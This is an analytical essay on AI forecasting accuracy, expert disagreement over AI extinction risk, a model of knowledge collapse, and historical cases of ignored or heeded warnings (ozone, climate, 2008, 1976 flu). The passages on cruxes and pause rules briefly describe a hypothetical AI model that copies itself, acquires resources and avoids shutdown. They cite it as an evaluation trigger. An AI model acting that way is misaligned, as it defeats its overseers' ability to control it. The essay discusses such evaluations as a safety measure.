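The working paper *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes how AI could damage shared knowledge even if its advice is accurate. In its model, good decisions need both general knowledge, such as how financial markets work, and knowledge of the particular case, such as when an investor will need the money. Each makes the other more useful. People who study a problem usually gain both kinds, and some of the general knowledge reaches others. The MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) gives the example of an engineer who tracks down a rare software bug to fix her own problem, then publishes a write-up that mostly helps other people. If an AI agent fixes the bug for her, she has less reason to investigate, and the write-up may never appear.

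Kallel and El Louadi model the process with a simple equation. If G is this year's stock of general knowledge, next year's is (1 − δ)G + λe, where δ is the share lost each year, e is the average effort people put into learning, and λ is how much knowledge each unit of effort adds.

Suppose that δ is 0.1 and λ is 0.08, and that people either study (e = 1) or don't (e = 0). The effort of studying counts as 2, and its benefit is 10 × G × (1 − a), where G is the stock of general knowledge and a is the accuracy of AI advice, from 0 to 1. Without AI, studying is worthwhile as long as G is above 0.2, and G can stay at 0.8 if everyone studies. With an accuracy of 0.5, studying is worthwhile only if G is above 0.4. G can still stay at 0.8, but a smaller shock would be enough to start a collapse. Once accuracy exceeds 0.75, studying is no longer worthwhile even when G is 0.8, so everyone stops and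 G halves about every six and a half years.

People would be pleased with the result at first. Suppose the quality of a decision is G multiplied by knowledge of the case. If G starts at 0.8 and people reach 0.6 on knowledge of the case through their own study, quality is 0.48 before AI. Advice with an accuracy of 0.8 raises it to 0.64 at once, but as G shrinks, quality falls below 0.48 in the third year. It falls even though each person was right to save the effort. This is why Acemoglu and colleagues find that moderately accurate AI can leave people better off than highly accurate AI.

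The example exaggerates how people respond, since everyone stops studying at the same moment. If a quarter of them kept studying regardless, perhaps because their profession required it, the stock would settle at 0.2 instead of falling to zero. In the full model too, collapse happens only if people cut their effort sharply as AI improves. Kallel and El Louadi stress that Acemoglu and colleagues have not estimated how strongly people respond. Robbins argues in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that adding overlapping generations, which the model lacks, would change its main results about stability.

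The case for waiting depends most on whether AI can produce general knowledge itself. Kallel and El Louadi criticise Acemoglu and colleagues' model for assuming that it can't, but an extension of the model does consider this possibility. In that extension, AI-generated data preserves some knowledge but doesn't remove the problem unless it can fully replace human effort. Someone who expects AI to do all of humanity's research well could accept the model and still prefer to wait, but they would have to trust that research at a time when fewer people might be able to check it.

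The model also supports a temporary moratorium on AI agents followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy, a policy Kallel and El Louadi consider politically infeasible. Better ways of pooling what people learn, such as public forums and open repositories, raise welfare in the model and make collapse less likely, and building them doesn't require more advanced AI.

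## How well do experts foresee AI progress, and does debate bring them to agree?

Anyone who wants to address AI risk in time has to act before the worst harm is visible, and so has to rely on forecasts. Researchers have checked how accurate past forecasts of AI progress were, and have tested whether debate brings people who disagree about the danger closer to agreement.

### The tournament of 2022

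The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The tournament, described in the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, brought together 89 experts on dangers such as AI and nuclear war and 80 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions. Participants had an incentive both to forecast accurately and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

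The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 percent. Those two forecasts can't be scored yet, but 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts on those questions with the outcomes. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual result.

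| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters, but it is hard to say by how much. They gave each of the four results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, multiplying these ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But largely the same advance in language models led to all four, and if they count as a single surprise, the evidence favours the experts by only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

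The forecasters overestimated progress in some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to remove far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one assuming that nothing would change and one extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend formula either.

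The tournament also gives little help in deciding whom to believe about extinction, because accuracy on the short-range questions had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk. This casts some doubt on Forethought's suggestion that AI forecasting systems could learn from short-range questions which arguments to trust over longer ranges. But the result is early, and the next questions don't resolve until 2030.

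In *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute introduced a public dashboard of risk estimates from several AI models and said that the best models now approach the accuracy of superforecasters. But if people's short-range accuracy reveals little about their judgement of long-term risk, the same may be true of AI models.

### Experts who keep expecting too little

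In 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year survey that regularly puts new questions to AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and the rest from disagreement between experts. A minister who consults only one expert, however candid, would therefore see only part of the uncertainty.

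In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14 percent of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute concludes in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress. But the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. According to a note below the institute's post, the leading earlier models had solved three between them, which makes the advance look smaller.

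Something similar happened in the spring of 2026, when the institute asked experts about the "time horizon" of AI systems. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, defines this as the length of the software tasks an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take humans. At 80 percent success, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours while the survey was still open, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Both cases concern programming, so they don't show that experts also underestimate how AI will affect jobs or politics.

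The experts still don't expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) soon. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If so, the median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance of 2039 or earlier. Multiplying the 80 and 25 percent chances gives roughly a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039. Superforecasters gave a slightly earlier median date, 2047.

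In another question, the institute asked what share of panelists would later choose "rapid progress" as the best description of events. It first reported the answers as the probability of rapid progress, which is a different quantity. A forecaster who was certain that 30 percent of the panel would choose "rapid" would also be certain that most would choose something else. The institute corrected its wording after critics noticed the error, as the comments under *Introducing LEAP* show.

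### Errors in the other direction

Some people have expected AI to progress faster than it has. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes how AI could go from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of its authors, graded its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, a figure they raised to about 75 percent in July 2026. They had a reason to be generous in grading their own work, but they chose a method that gave a less flattering result than the alternative they mention.

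The project's own dates have also moved a lot. In December 2025 it pushed its median for full coding automation three to five years later. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributed most of the shift to better modelling and less to new evidence. By April 2026 the date was moving earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had gone from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. An automated coder is AI good enough that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Part of the reason for the change was faster progress on METR's tests. Kokotajlo had also been impressed by a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, and lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one.

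In 2023, the median forecast on Metaculus, a public prediction site, was that a weak form of general AI would arrive around 2026. By the middle of 2026, the median had moved to 2028. Someone who gives an event a 50 percent chance of happening by a certain year has to move their median later if that year passes without it, so a later date isn't always a sign of poor forecasting.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compares several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. He thinks a good rule would have been to assume that whatever company leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months. He says his own forecasts were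 also too slow. However, 18 months is a short period, and people who always predict rapid progress will look good whenever progress is rapid.

Forecasts shifted again in November 2026. Four METR researchers who had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic estimated that AI progress there was roughly twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI itself, though they would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's contribution alone had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at under 4 percent. They all now think that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They put the chance of AI that can automate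 all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

The panel's answers imply a 20 percent chance of something comparable by 2039. The definitions differ, and the panel answered six months before METR's report, so some experts may have changed their minds. Even so, the two groups' forecasts are more than a decade apart on a question that matters to almost any plan for AI.

### Twenty-two people try to settle it

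The institute has also tried to close such a gap through an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out exactly where they differ and what evidence would settle it. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) recruited 22 participants with opposed views on whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned participants were experts in relevant fields, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. Participants typically spent dozens of hours reading and debating.

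Neither group moved much towards the other. The concerned group's median was 20 percent and the sceptics' was 0.12 percent. Both groups had engaged with the opposing arguments at length, so ignorance of the other side's views is unlikely to explain the gap.

Participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that events would answer by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates most. A leading candidate was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer to one of the best cruxes would, on average, narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by about one percentage point, or 5 percent. Even if a society found twenty independent questions that good, each closing 5 percent of the remaining gap, the groups would still be about seven points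 apart.

Researchers may be able to find better questions. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested one method of finding them, in which experts draw simplified diagrams of events that would raise or lower their estimates of the risk. The collaboration was also small, and its organisers chose participants because they disagreed. Officials who have never thought much about AI might be easier to persuade, whether the arguments are good or bad.

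### Rational people who cannot agree to disagree

The result is puzzling given a theorem that the mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976. It applies to two people who start with the same probabilities (a common prior) and update them correctly by the rules of probability. If their new estimates for some event are common knowledge between them, those estimates must be equal, even if the two people have seen different evidence.

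Suppose two engineers each think there is a 10 percent chance that a dam is unsafe. Each then runs a separate test, which triples the odds of danger if it gives an alarm and cuts them to a third if it doesn't. The first engineer gets an alarm and moves to 25 percent, while the second gets none and moves to just under 4 percent. They tell each other only these estimates. Each can work out from the other's estimate what the other's test showed, and because the two results cancel, both return to 10 percent.

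The participants in the collaboration knew one another's estimates, so they roughly met that condition of the theorem, but they probably didn't have a common prior. If the second engineer had started from 0.1 percent instead of 10, the two could have shared everything they knew and still been a hundredfold apart.

Aumann's theorem also requires each person to be sure that the other reasons correctly. A sceptic may suspect that people go into AI safety because they are already worried, so their high estimates reflect who enters the field more than how dangerous AI is. An expert may think superforecasters know too little about the technology. If either is unsure how well the other reasons, the other's estimate is less informative, so there is less cause to move towards it. People also dislike admitting in front of colleagues that they were wrong, which the theorem doesn't account for.

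### Why the disagreement lasts

Different priors could explain the gap in the collaboration, but only if they differed enormously. To get from 0.12 percent to 20 percent, a sceptic would have to multiply the odds by about 200. Five independent surprises, each three times as likely if the concerned group is right, would be enough. That is possible, but the four AI results from the 2022 tournament show how easily several surprises can turn out to be one. Vox's *Why can't anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024) traced part of the dispute to the burden of proof. Someone who thinks claims of catastrophe need extraordinary evidence will start from a much lower number than someone who thinks developers must show that a new kind of mind is safe.

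The groups may also have different worldviews, especially about how fast societies change. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the two sides were much closer when they considered the next thousand years and a wider range of severe outcomes than extinction or collapse. Many sceptics apparently accept that AI could end badly for humanity but doubt that this could happen this century. These sceptics have much in common with Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread over decades.

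The expert panel provides a rough test of how much the speed of AI progress matters. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The median answer was 2 percent if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. That is a fivefold difference, while the medians in the adversarial collaboration differed by a factor of more than 160. The outcomes aren't identical, but disagreement about the pace of AI seems unlikely to explain the gap alone. Some of the panel's experts also expected early disasters to lead to protective rules before anything so deadly could happen, which is a belief about governments that no measurement of AI would settle.

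The evidence so far may also fit both sides' views. In a pilot study with the institute, METR (2025) noted that people still disagree significantly about what measurements of AI's research ability imply. For example, suppose the time horizon of AI systems doubles in four months. One forecaster thinks every later doubling will also take four months, and another thinks each will take 10 percent less time than the one before. The first expects two doublings to take 8 months and the second expects 7.6, a difference no existing test could detect. But for twenty doublings, the first expects 80 months and the second only 35.

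According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), such disagreements can lead to "vastly different predictions". In a reply to titotal, a pseudonymous critic of the project's forecasts, one commenter changed a single setting in the project's model so that time horizons grew at a steady exponential rate with training compute. This delayed the predicted arrival of the automated coder to 2042.

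Newer evidence has not ended the argument. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, uses internal data from OpenAI and Google on the work their staff give to AI. Naam argues that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than METR's tests or *AI 2027* would suggest, and that the gap widened between June and October 2026. METR's estimate for Anthropic relies instead on scores on well-specified tests, the kind of measure Naam distrusts. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic also redacted the most important evidence from METR's report, saying it could help competitors. One sceptic complained that too much was missing. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is very worried about AI, also said that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

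These explanations can all be true, but they seem to apply to different parts of the dispute. People do revise their views on the speed of AI in response to events. Between 2025 and 2026, the panel's members twice rated, on a ten-point scale, how important AI would be by 2040. Among those who answered both times, the experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between them halved in nine months. That would be surprising if fixed priors or worldviews were the only cause of the disagreement. There has been far less evidence about whether very capable AI would kill people on a vast scale, and priors and worldviews probably matter more on that question.

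New evidence also changes some people's views more than others'. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that METR's staff had not expected a substantial speed-up and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz says he was hardly surprised, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been claiming a similar speed-up for months. If he is right, informed people knew of the companies' claims but gave them little weight until an outside organisation confirmed them. They may have had good reason, since companies benefit from making their products sound powerful.

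### Agreeing on a rule instead of a number

A strategy that needs everyone to agree on the probability of catastrophe before anyone acts will probably fail. The two groups in the collaboration were informed and willing to talk, but their estimates still ended up more than a hundredfold apart. Governments and companies would have to agree under worse conditions, with money and national rivalry involved. Waiting for clearer evidence is also risky, because the evidence may come too late to use.

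People who disagree about the risk of extinction from AI can still agree on a rule for when to pause. Suppose a proposed treaty would require a costly pause if independent testers found that an AI model could copy itself and avoid being shut down. For a sceptic who thinks there is a 2 percent chance of such a finding before the treaty expires, the expected cost of signing is only 2 percent of the cost of a pause. For a worried colleague who puts the chance at 50 percent, the expected cost is half that of a pause, but he thinks the pause would be worth it, so both could sign.

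The rule has to be binding and precise, because the sceptic's view of the danger may barely change after the finding, and she will then bear the full burden of following the rule. If the conditions are vague, the two sides are likely to have a second argument about whether the event has happened. After METR's report, Cotra wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" set in its own safety policy. Because the report's key evidence is redacted, other readers have little way to check that.

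Such a rule also works only if the evidence arrives in time. The tournament's next questions and the collaboration's cruxes run to 2030, while Lifland and colleagues expect AI to be able to replace human AI researchers in 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of that at somewhat under half and warns against plans that work only if it happens or that assume more time. For testers, that means publishing results they can get within months, on questions whose answers both sides agreed beforehand would matter.

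## Were past disasters caused by failures to understand the warnings?

Today's forecasts of AI risk can't yet be checked against outcomes, but many older warnings can. If past disasters mostly happened because people misread the warnings, better societal epistemics would probably make the AI transition safer. If people mostly understood the warnings and carried on anyway, the case for improving societal epistemics is weaker.

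Two questions help sort the cases: which of the five steps from evidence to response failed, and would accurate beliefs have changed what the people responsible did? The second question is needed because knowing about a danger may not change what people do, as in Derna, where officials had known for years about cracks in the dams above the city.

History can't be rerun, so the second question needs indirect evidence, which is less conclusive than an experiment. One kind is how people behaved with their own money, when their job gave them no reason to pretend. Another is how countries or companies behaved when they had the same information but different interests. A third is whether behaviour changed when the costs changed but beliefs did not.

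### Why warnings look clearer afterwards

People who know how an event turned out overestimate how predictable it was. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave volunteers the same short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Those who didn't know the result put the chance of a British victory at about one third. Those who had been told that the British won put it at more than half. Asking people to answer as if they didn't know the result did not remove this hindsight bias. An investigator who reads a worried memo after a crash knows the outcome, like the second group, but the official who first received the memo did not.

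Past disasters also give a biased picture of warnings, because people study disasters and forget most warnings that came to nothing. Imagine 1,000 warnings that look equally serious, of which 20 are correct. If governments ignore them all, 20 disasters follow, and an investigator will find that a clear warning preceded every one. But for a minister who received one of those warnings, the chance that it was correct was only 2 percent. She might still have been wise to act if precautions took little money or effort.

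Successful warnings can disappear from the record too. Before the year 2000, companies and governments spent heavily on repairing software that stored years as two digits. Few serious failures followed, and people still argue about whether the repairs prevented them or the danger was never that great. A fair set of cases therefore needs at least one averted disaster and one false alarm.

### Ozone: a treaty before the proof

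In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. This ozone shields life on the ground from ultraviolet light. The same light would split chlorine atoms off the CFCs, and each atom could destroy many thousands of ozone molecules because the reaction releases the chlorine again. Their mechanism was plausible, but nobody had measured any ozone loss.

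The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, when other propellants were already cheap. It did much less about refrigeration and other uses. For a while the danger seemed to be shrinking. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 16 percent of the ozone layer, but by 1984 its estimate had fallen to between 2 and 4 percent.

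In May 1985, three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station was about a third thinner than in earlier decades. No model had predicted this hole. An American satellite had also recorded the low values, but its software flagged them as probable errors, and NASA's scientists had not yet worked out what they meant. The delay came in assessing the readings, after the satellite had already detected the hole.

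Twenty-four countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 and agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Scientists were still debating whether chlorine or natural changes in the atmosphere had caused the Antarctic ozone hole. Measurements that month from research aircraft flying out of southern Chile showed that ozone was lowest where a chlorine compound was most abundant, but the results came out only after the signing. An expert panel confirmed the role of CFCs in March 1988, and two years later governments agreed to phase them out completely.

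The science was necessary for this result. CFCs are neither poisonous nor flammable, so without Molina and Rowland's work nobody would have had much reason to give them up. But the same papers were available everywhere, so differences in knowledge don't easily explain why governments drew different conclusions. The United States and the Nordic countries wanted deep cuts, while the European Community, whose chemical companies exported a lot of CFCs, long preferred a limit on production capacity.

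Cheap substitutes for use in refrigeration did not yet exist at the time of the treaty, though they are a popular explanation for it. DuPont, the largest producer, had cut back its search for them around 1980. In 1986 it said it could have some ready in about five years if regulation created a market. So the prospect of regulation helped bring about the substitutes, and expecting them made regulation easier to accept.

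National self-interest probably explains why governments didn't wait for proof. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cuts would cost the country about $21 billion, and that the benefits, mostly fewer deaths from skin cancer, would exceed $1.3 trillion even if no other country joined in. The benefit estimate is rough because it extends far into the future and depends on how one values a life, but it exceeds the cost by so much that precision hardly mattered. Even with only a 20 percent chance that the scientists were right, the expected benefit would have been about $260 billion, or 12 times the cost.

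Dividing the credit into percentages makes little sense, because the treaty might have failed if any one of these factors had been missing. Timing doesn't separate their effects either. In March 1985 governments agreed on a convention without binding cuts, and by September 1987 they had accepted large ones. The British team announced the hole and DuPont changed its position, both between those dates.

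### Climate: the company that knew

Carbon dioxide looked like a similar problem, and scientists at Exxon (later ExxonMobil), one of the largest oil companies, understood it early. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) collected all the publicly available temperature projections that the company's scientists had reported between 1977 and 2003. They found 16, in seven internal memos and five scientific papers, and compared each with the warming that followed.

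Ten of the 16 projections (63 percent) agreed with the observed rise in temperature, within statistical uncertainty. Twelve agreed once the researchers adjusted for differences between the greenhouse gas levels the scientists had assumed and the actual levels. Some graphs contained several scenarios, and if each graph or table is counted only once, the result is ten out of 12, or 83 percent. The projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, while 18 academic and government projections from about the same period averaged 0.19°C.

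Supran and colleagues also calculated a skill score, which compares a projection's error with the error of assuming no warming. A perfect projection scores 100 percent, and one that does worse than that baseline scores below zero. The company's own models averaged 72 percent. The projections that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988, which helped make global warming a public issue, scored between 38 and 66 percent.

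The study's findings call for some caution. Four of the 16 projections came from outside the company, and its scientists only passed them on. The study used internal memos that journalists, archives and the company have published, so others may exist. Two of the three researchers have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies and supported divestment campaigns, and the study's funding record lists the Rockefeller Family Fund. But the researchers applied the same tests others had used on academic models, and anyone can compare a published graph with the temperatures recorded since.

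But the company's chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote publicly in 2000 that science could not yet confirm that fossil fuels had led to any significant warming. Exxon's scientists had predicted between 1979 and 1985 that human influence on the climate would become detectable in 2000, give or take five years. According to a 1988 internal memo, the company's public strategy was to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions". Accurate projections don't prove that the executives believed them, but the scientists briefed management repeatedly, and one 1982 briefing circulated widely.

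Exxon's scientists published some of their projections in journals, though, and academics knew as much as they did, so the company did not keep the world ignorant. If its campaign worked, it weakened shared acceptance by making the public and politicians less sure of something scientists had already established.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises the science for governments, published its first report in 1990. Annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than 60 percent since then. Ignorance, manufactured doubt and the cost of acting could each explain some of the increase.

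Political leaders' ignorance of the science explains little of the failure to limit climate change. Governments set up the IPCC and approve its main conclusions line by line, and nearly all of them joined a 1992 treaty to prevent dangerous interference with the climate. Doubt probably mattered more in the United States, where opinion on climate change split along party lines. But more than half of the growth in emissions came from China, whose government accepted the science and wanted its economy to grow. Few Norwegian politicians deny that fossil fuels warm the planet, and Norway has taxed carbon since 1991, but it still exports large amounts of oil and gas.

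The remaining explanation is cost. Suppose a country suffers 3 percent of the world's climate damage and can avoid a tonne of emissions for $30. If each tonne does $100 of damage worldwide, the cut is worth making for humanity, but the country gains only $3. Convincing its leaders that the damage is twice as high raises their gain to $6, still well below the $30 cost. By contrast, the United States expected that cutting CFCs to protect the ozone layer would bring it more than 60 times the cost, even if it acted alone. Climate change also has no agreed danger point that governments could plan around, and in experiments people cooperate less when they don't know where such a threshold lies.

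Solar power offers a rough test. Installations grew quickly in the 2010s, including in Texas, where many politicians remain sceptical about climate change. Beliefs had changed much less than the price of solar panels, which fell by about 90 percent over the decade.

Even so, accurate beliefs had some effect. The European Union's emissions have fallen by about a third since 1990, partly because of policies that make little sense unless one accepts climate science. The collapse of heavy industry in eastern Europe also helped. The effects of doubt and cost are also hard to separate completely. If campaigns like Exxon's delayed carbon taxes and research subsidies, they also delayed the fall in the price of clean energy.

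### The 2008 crisis: did the insiders know?

American house prices roughly doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30 percent. Banks had been bundling mortgages and selling shares in the bundles to investors, a practice called securitisation, and losses on these investments helped set off the worst financial crisis since the 1930s. Many people thought the bankers must have seen the crash coming. If the bankers did foresee it, the problem was greed, and better information would not have helped.

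Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, tested this by looking at what such people did with their own homes. They drew 400 mid-level managers in mortgage securitisation, such as traders and vice presidents, from the attendance list of a large industry conference in early 2006. For comparison, they chose 400 stock analysts who did not cover homebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not practise real-estate law. They used public records to trace every home these 1,200 people bought or sold from 2000 to 2010. Managers who expected a crash should have sold homes before it, or at least avoided buying more.

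They did neither. In 2005, the securitisation managers bought about 12 second homes or more expensive replacements per 100 homeowners, compared with seven for the analysts and eight for the lawyers. After adjusting for age and for already owning several homes, Cheng and colleagues found a clear difference from the analysts, but the smaller difference from the lawyers could have been chance. The managers also sold slightly fewer homes than the analysts each year from 2004 to 2006. They were especially eager to buy in southern California, where the bubble was larger than in New York.

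All three groups would have done better if they had kept the homes they owned in 2000 and never traded. Measured against that strategy, the managers lost 2.7 percentage points more than the analysts. Those who sold mortgage securities did about six points worse than those who invested in them. If the sellers had known a disaster was coming, one would expect them to have done better than the investors.

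The managers probably overestimated how long their high incomes would last, rather than seeing the crash coming and simply enjoying their bonuses. Between 2007 and 2009 they sold many of the homes they had bought during the boom. Cheng and colleagues also found little sign that they spent less relative to their income, as people might if they expected the bonuses to stop. The average income of managers who bought homes did rise, from about $246,000 before the boom to $339,000 during it, according to rough figures from mortgage applications, but the stock analysts had good years too.

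The study also could not rule out that some managers protected themselves in ways that property records don't show, such as by betting against housing stocks. It reveals little about their view of subprime loans (loans to borrowers with poor credit), which they did not take out themselves. A trader could mock a particular bundle of loans in an email and still think that house prices would never fall nationwide. Anyone who had already left the business in alarm would not have been at the conference.

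Their beliefs about house prices seem to have been wrong, but correct beliefs might not have prevented the crisis. Credit Slips' *Why Housing?* (2012), a post on a blog about credit and bankruptcy, blames incentives instead. In its account, the bubble grew when banks began to securitise mortgages privately instead of going through the government-backed agencies. Borrowers and investors could not easily see what was in the new products, and the firms in the middle exploited this for short-term gain. A manager who foresaw the crash might have sold his second home but kept packaging loans to earn his bonuses.

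Bad incentives and mistaken beliefs are compatible explanations because, as Cheng and colleagues point out, bad incentives can distort beliefs. People find it easier to believe that house prices will keep rising if their salaries depend on it. Cheng and colleagues also note that their tests cannot show why the managers were unaware.

### The watchdog that missed it

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) gave few clear warnings between 2004 and 2007 and largely endorsed financial practices in the United States and Britain, according to its Independent Evaluation Office's *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011). The IMF earned nothing from American mortgages, and one of its main tasks is to warn countries of economic danger, so its failure suggests that incentives to sell bad loans were not the only reason people missed the danger.

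The first failure was in how IMF staff assessed the risks. Most of them were macroeconomists who believed that markets would discipline themselves and that rich countries were unlikely to have a crisis. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office calls this groupthink, the tendency of a close-knit group of similar people not to question its basic assumptions. The staff were also reluctant to contradict American and British officials, who had better data and large teams of economists. And they noticed evidence for their main worry, a sudden fall in the dollar, more readily than evidence of other dangers.

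The evaluators thought that more data would not have been enough. The staff had ignored or misread figures they already had on lending and household debt. In April 2008, the Fund published an estimate of the financial sector's losses without access to any new data.

The Fund also communicated warnings poorly. Its report on financial stability mentioned some of the risks, but in general terms and alongside a reassuring overall outlook. Nearly half of the surveyed staff in the departments that dealt with individual countries said they seldom or never used it. Raghuram Rajan, the Fund's own chief economist, had warned in August 2005 that new financial products could make a severe crisis more likely. Several senior staff told the evaluators that strongly contrarian views could "ruin one's career", while nobody was penalized for a conventional view that proved wrong.

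The IMF had bad incentives too, though they differed from the banks' incentives. Its economists did not profit from the bubble, but they were safer agreeing with one another. This matters for societal epistemics because the Fund already had enough money and equipment. Rewarding people for raising well-argued doubts and making departments read one another's work might have improved its warnings, though governments would still have had to believe them and act.

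The IMF's staff accepted the recommendations but not the whole diagnosis. In a formal reply, they called groupthink "as much a description as an explanation" (IMF, 2011). They wrote that they had arguably considered the contrarian views but misjudged them against the much larger body of mainstream evidence. They also argued that hiring a more varied staff might not have helped, because most financial experts of every background had missed the crisis too. They added that a lack of data on banks' hidden risks had severely hampered them.

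This is partly self-defence, but it is a good reminder of hindsight bias. A minority view that turned out to be right looks more convincing now than it did in 2006, when it was one of many minority views. The staff also objected to the advice that the Fund should err on the side of stressing risks more often. More warnings would mean more false alarms, and governments might learn to ignore the warnings.

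### The pandemic that never came

The American government had made that mistake in 1976. That February, a soldier at Fort Dix, a base in New Jersey, died of a new influenza virus, and tests suggested that around 200 others had caught it. The virus resembled the one that scientists then believed had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed tens of millions of people. In March, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole population.

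Unlike in the COVID-19 pandemic, almost every step happened early. Doctors detected the virus within weeks, health officials took their concerns straight to the president, and Congress quickly funded the vaccine. Vaccination began in October and reached more than 40 million people. But the virus never spread beyond the base. In December the government stopped the programme because the vaccine seemed to cause Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, in about one in 100,000 recipients. A few dozen people died.

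Acting on a warning can be a reasonable decision even if it turns out to be a false alarm. If officials had put the chance of a pandemic at 2 percent, and expected the vaccine to save 50,000 lives if one came, the programme would have saved 1,000 lives on average. That is far more than the vaccine's side effect killed, so going ahead would have been reasonable even if they had known about the side effect.

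But officials would have done better to make the vaccine, store it, and begin injections only at the first sign of spread. By October, the southern hemisphere had gone through its influenza season without an outbreak of the new virus, which should have lowered everyone's estimate of the danger. Storing the vaccine would also have been risky, because influenza can spread faster than a government can vaccinate. Still, the plan did not state what evidence would lead officials to stop or wait, and changing course was hard once the president had publicly committed himself. As in 2008, the failure was one of assessment, but this time the danger was overestimated rather than underestimated.

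### What four cases can tell

| Case | Was the warning right? | Where the chain failed | Would accurate beliefs have changed the action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Yes | Assessment was slow, but the chain held | They did, helped by self-interest |
| Climate | Yes | Shared acceptance in some countries, action in most | Only in part, because acting alone brought little gain |
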